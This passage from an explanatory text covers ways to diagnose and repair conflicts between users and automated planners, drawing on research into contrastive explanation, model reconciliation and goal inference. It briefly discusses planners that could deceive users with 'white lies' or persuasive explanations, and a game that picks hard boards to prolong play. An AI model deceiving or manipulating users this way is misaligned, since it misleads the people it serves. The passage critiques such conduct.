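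The court made no finding either way, and GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* attributes the account of what the technical information proved to EA. The plaintiffs may have stopped for other reasons, such as the expense, but their decision still counts in EA's favour because they had something to gain by continuing and, according to EA, had seen evidence that ordinary players don't see. EA denied using the patented technology anywhere in the three series, but ruled out "anything similar" only for Ultimate Team matches. The complaint, however, also covered other forms of adaptive difficulty, and one plaintiff's son had played only single-player modes.

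The plaintiffs may have sincerely wanted unadjusted matches and still been wrong about what the games did. Players can learn from EA's statement that the company denied adjusting matches and that the plaintiffs withdrew, but they cannot inspect the technical information that EA says settled the matter.

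## Finding the cause of a conflict and correcting it

Suppose that a delivery planner tells a courier to visit a bakery, then a clinic, then a school. She rejects the plan because she wants to go to the clinic first. The log records one override whatever her reason, but different reasons call for different repairs:

| Why she rejects the plan | What would fix it |
|---|---|
| The clinic's loading bay fills up early, and finding another space takes ten minutes. | Change the objective, so that the planner counts parking time as well as driving time. |
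| She has swapped her van for a cargo bike and can reach the clinic by a path. | Correct the system's picture of the user by updating her vehicle. |
| She expects to use the short road to the clinic, which closed this morning. | Correct the user's picture of the system and its options by telling her about the closure. |
| She wants the clinic to get its medicines first, but her employer allows only the fastest route. | Change who sets the objective, for instance by letting couriers reorder stops if this adds no more than ten minutes. |

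Fixing the wrong cause can do harm. If the courier just doesn't know about the closed road, a permanent rule that puts the clinic first will slow her down every day until the road reopens. If her objection is about parking, telling her about the road does not answer it.

### Asking why this plan and not that one

A contrastive question asks why a plan does one thing rather than another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. In the most common form, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

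When a user asks why the planner did not choose an alternative, the software turns that alternative into a constraint and the planner solves the problem again. The user compares the two plans and can add further constraints until they accept a plan or understand why the original was better.

The courier's original route takes 10 minutes to the bakery, 6 to the clinic, 10 to the school and 10 back to the depot, for a total of 36 minutes. If the clinic has to come first, the best route takes 12 minutes to the clinic, 6 to the bakery, 14 to the school and 10 back, for a total of 42.

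Her response to these figures can reveal the cause. If she was counting on the short road, she will see 12 minutes where she expected 4. By her estimate, going to the clinic first would have taken 34 minutes, so her choice was sensible given what she knew. If parking is the problem, she can point out that the 36-minute route takes 46. If she rides a bike, several of the times will look wrong to her. If she accepts every figure and still wants to start with the clinic, she and her employer disagree about what matters, which better data will not resolve.

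The comparison can also show that the planner missed a better plan. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to standard planning problems, the new plan was sometimes better by the planner's own measure. One plan's duration fell from 256 to about 171. In such cases the user's alternative also serves the system's objective, so there is no conflict and the operator should improve the search. The method does not always produce an answer, since the planner failed to find a plan in the time allowed for 86 of 840 constrained problems.

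In a second user study, 20 people used the method to examine a plan for two warehouse robots. Half saw the costs and highlighted differences between plans, and gave the explanations a median satisfaction score of 4 out of 5. The other half, who saw neither, gave a median of 3. The reported significance level implies that the analysis treated each person's several answers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The study also did not measure whether people ended up with plans they preferred.

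Sometimes no plan can satisfy the user's constraint. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) proposes explaining this by naming a necessary step that no allowed plan can reach. Of 39 people who judged sample explanations, 37 preferred a short one to a list of three failed plans.

A constraint repairs only the current plan. As Krarup and colleagues acknowledge, it may not produce a satisfactory result if the starting point or the goal changes. The courier's plan for tomorrow may again fail to account for parking unless the operator also corrects the objective.

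### Correcting the user's beliefs

Model reconciliation is a method for cases in which the user's beliefs differ from the planner's data. It was introduced by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, and looks for the smallest correction to the user's beliefs that makes the plan the best one by those beliefs. Let $M^H$ be the user's model of the problem, $\pi^*$ the planner's chosen plan, and $E$ a set of corrections taken from the planner's own model. The method looks for the smallest $E$ such that

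$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*(M^H + E)$$

where $C(\pi^*, M)$ is the cost of the plan according to model $M$, and $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the best plan according to that model.

The courier needs only one correction, which is that the short road is closed. Once she knows this, she can see that 36 minutes is the best available time. If she is also wrong about the bakery's opening hours, the explanation leaves that out as long as the hours do not affect the route.

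The smallest correction that makes a plan understandable may stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who does not know this would see the tucking as wasted effort until told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if they later learn that the robot also has to crouch, without knowing that tucking the arm makes it crouch, they would expect a separate crouching step and the plan would look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation that covers everything relevant to the plan can prevent this.

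In computer tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, two or three corrections were enough. As the number of differences rose from three to ten, the time needed to find them for one problem grew from 18 seconds to nearly two hours.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method with people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search robot in a damaged building and had a map that might be out of date. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether the robot's plan was the best, and lost 20 for a wrong judgement and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

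However, the robot could carry out every plan in the study and its corrections were accurate, so the study could not show what happens when the user is right and the planner is wrong. This is the method's main risk, because it only ever moves the user's beliefs towards the planner's data. Suppose the short road reopened at eight, but the planner's data still list it as closed. The method would tell a courier who had just driven along the road that it was closed, and lead her to give up a 34-minute route for a 36-minute one.

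Greater trust makes this worse if users stop checking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without examining them closely. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that when a language model refined its plans, users trusted it more but did not become significantly better at judging the plans. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made the error easy to see, for instance by highlighting where a suggested path crossed a wall. A delivery planner could similarly show when it last received news about the road, so the courier could tell that the news was old.

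Users also need a way to respond. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue in which the user can reject a correction, object that the plan would fail, or reply with a shorter plan. The courier would reply that the road is open, and the planner's data would then need correcting instead of her beliefs.

The original method uses only corrections that agree with the planner's data. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) considers such "white lies", which might make an explanation shorter or easier to follow. Even true corrections leave some room for manipulation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) observes that there can be several smallest corrections and that users value them differently, so an operator could pick the most persuasive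 one.

### Recovering the intended goal

A user's false belief about the planner can also distort their request. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example of the household robot that makes tea with poor leaves, the user also gives the robot a plan to fetch a ladder, climb to the good leaves, and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it cannot follow the plan, but the plan is still evidence of what the user wants.

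The goal-alignment algorithm works out what the user's plan would achieve if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. The resulting list includes having tea, having good leaves and having used the ladder. The intended goal must consist of the stated goal (tea) and possibly other items on the list. If the robot can achieve everything on the list with another plan, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks about one item at a time, such as whether the user cares that it uses the ladder.

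To choose its questions, the algorithm estimates how likely each fact $f$ is to be part of the intended goal $G^*$:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the length of the user's plan, and $C(\pi_f)$ is the length of the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and $f$, according to the user's beliefs. $\beta$ expresses how efficiently the algorithm assumes people plan. Suppose the user's plan has six steps, tea with good leaves needs all six, and tea with some incidental fact, such as an open cupboard, needs only three. With $\beta = 1$, the good leaves get a weight of 1 and the open cupboard about 0.05, because a person who wanted only tea would have had no reason to take the longer route.

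The use of the ladder also gets a high weight because it too would explain the extra steps, so the robot has to ask. It also considers how much an answer would help, since there is little point in asking about a fact it can easily achieve anyway. It stops when it has a plan that covers every fact the user has confirmed and every fact it has not asked about, or when the user insists on something impossible. In the tea example, this took an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

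Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one condition from each goal and some facts from the simulated user's beliefs. Thirteen problems needed no questions. In the block-stacking problems, the algorithm avoided very few questions, asking, for example, 7.3 of a possible 8. In one problem about planetary rovers, it asked 29.3 of 55, more than most people would answer to plan a weekend trip.

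Rewording an objective sometimes does not help. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. The user has confused the two switches, so any objective that looks right to the user will make the machine press the unsafe one. The operator therefore has to correct the user's belief about the switches, or find out which outcome the user wants and aim for that directly.

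The paper's algorithm takes the second approach. It infers from the stated objective which situations the user may have expected the machine to reach or avoid, and asks the user about them when it cannot satisfy all the possible expectations at once. In grid problems with up to 144 squares, the average number of questions ranged from about 1 to 14. A method that made the same inferences but asked no questions usually violated at least one expectation.

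The tests in both papers used simulated users who always answered correctly, and both algorithms had complete access to the user's mistaken beliefs. An operator would have to discover those beliefs first, which may be harder than asking about the goal.

### Adjusting trade-offs and meanings

Some conflicts arise because the system gives the right considerations the wrong weights. Harland and colleagues, whose proposal to read users' facial expressions appeared earlier, would train a set of policies in advance, each with a different trade-off. A cleaning robot might have one policy that cleans thoroughly and another that avoids disturbing people. It starts with a default, observes the user's reaction and chooses another policy if necessary. One version calculates the change in the weight of objective $i$ as

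$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ is the user's reaction on a scale where 0 is average, $R_i$ is the result on that objective, $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the response, and $\tau_i$ is a threshold. As written, an average reaction still lowers every weight by $\tau_i$, so a working version would have to use the threshold as a cut-off instead.

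The system can switch straight to the policy that best fits the new weights, or move to a neighbouring one. Small steps make its behaviour more stable but take longer to correct a large error. Either way, it can only choose among trade-offs it has already learned, so switching won't help the courier if none of the delivery planner's policies accounts for parking.

Sometimes the user and the system attach different meanings to the same word. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. An alignment game is an exchange in which the two sides find such a difference, correct it and check the result.

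Suppose a traveller asks for a "relaxed" day, and the planner minimises walking when the traveller wanted a late start. If the traveller then asks for something "more relaxed", the planner might remove a museum they were looking forward to. Under Subramonyam and colleagues' approach, the planner would show how it interpreted "relaxed", so the traveller could add the starting time and give it priority. The traveller could also supply a missing fact ("we land at midnight") or suggest a comparison ("like a day at home, with one outing"). The exchange ends when any remaining difference no longer matters for the task.

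Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that a displayed interpretation may not match what drives the AI's output, so a user could correct the display and still get the wrong result. They illustrate the approach by reinterpreting problems that users had with three existing programs, but have not yet tested whether it reduces the work of correcting an AI. Harland and colleagues did not test policy switching in their paper either. Of the methods described here, only contrastive explanation and model reconciliation were evaluated in user studies, and those were small.

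### Repairs that make things worse

A system that responds to every sign of displeasure will often change a setting that was right. Suppose that a game's current difficulty suits 90 per cent of players. Players scowl after 30 per cent of matches if it suits them and 60 per cent if it does not. After one scowl, the chance that the setting is wrong is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 18\%$$

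Changing the difficulty at this point would usually be a mistake. If the player scowls in four matches out of four, the chance that a change is right rises to 64 per cent, assuming each reaction is independent of the others. The game could also ask the player after the second or third scowl.

A fix for one person can harm another. If the courier goes to the clinic first, the clinic gets its delivery 4 minutes earlier, but the bakery waits 8 minutes longer and the school 6. If the operator adds parking time to every route because van drivers complained, cyclists may get detours that avoid parking problems they don't have. A separate setting for each vehicle would prevent this, but it wouldn't help where people share the outcome. In Activision's test, for example, tighter skill matching helped most players but harmed the best.

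Technical repairs are least promising when the operator benefits from the conflict. The Electronic Arts puzzle game described earlier chose hard boards whenever its model predicted that losing would lead to more rounds. Better predictions for each player would make it more effective at prolonging play, including for players who would rather win. Explaining the choice of board would mean telling players that it was picked to keep them playing longer, which a company has little reason to do. In these cases, the repair has to change either who sets the objective, for example by letting players choose their own win rate, or what the operator gains. A publisher that sells a game at a fixed price earns less from stretching out a level than one that sells extra lives. Operators may need pressure from competitors, customers or the law before they make such changes.

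### Checking that a repair worked

Before releasing a repair, an operator can test it by replaying old cases. A planner that now counts parking should produce different routes where couriers rejected a plan because of parking, and mostly the same routes where they were satisfied. The test should include rejections that the operator did not use to design the repair, because the repair may work only on the cases it was designed from. Replays cannot show how people will react to the new plans, so the operator also needs the randomised tests and samples of accepted plans that it would use to detect a conflict. It should also check how the change affects people who never see the planner, such as the bakery's staff.

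A test of explanations has to include some plans that users ought to reject. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of good plans from 60 to 90 per cent, and of bad plans from 20 to 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the plans are good, the share of correct decisions rises from 64 to 80 per cent. If only half are good, it falls from 70 to 65 per cent. Acceptance rises in both cases, so an operator that measured only acceptance would count both as successes.
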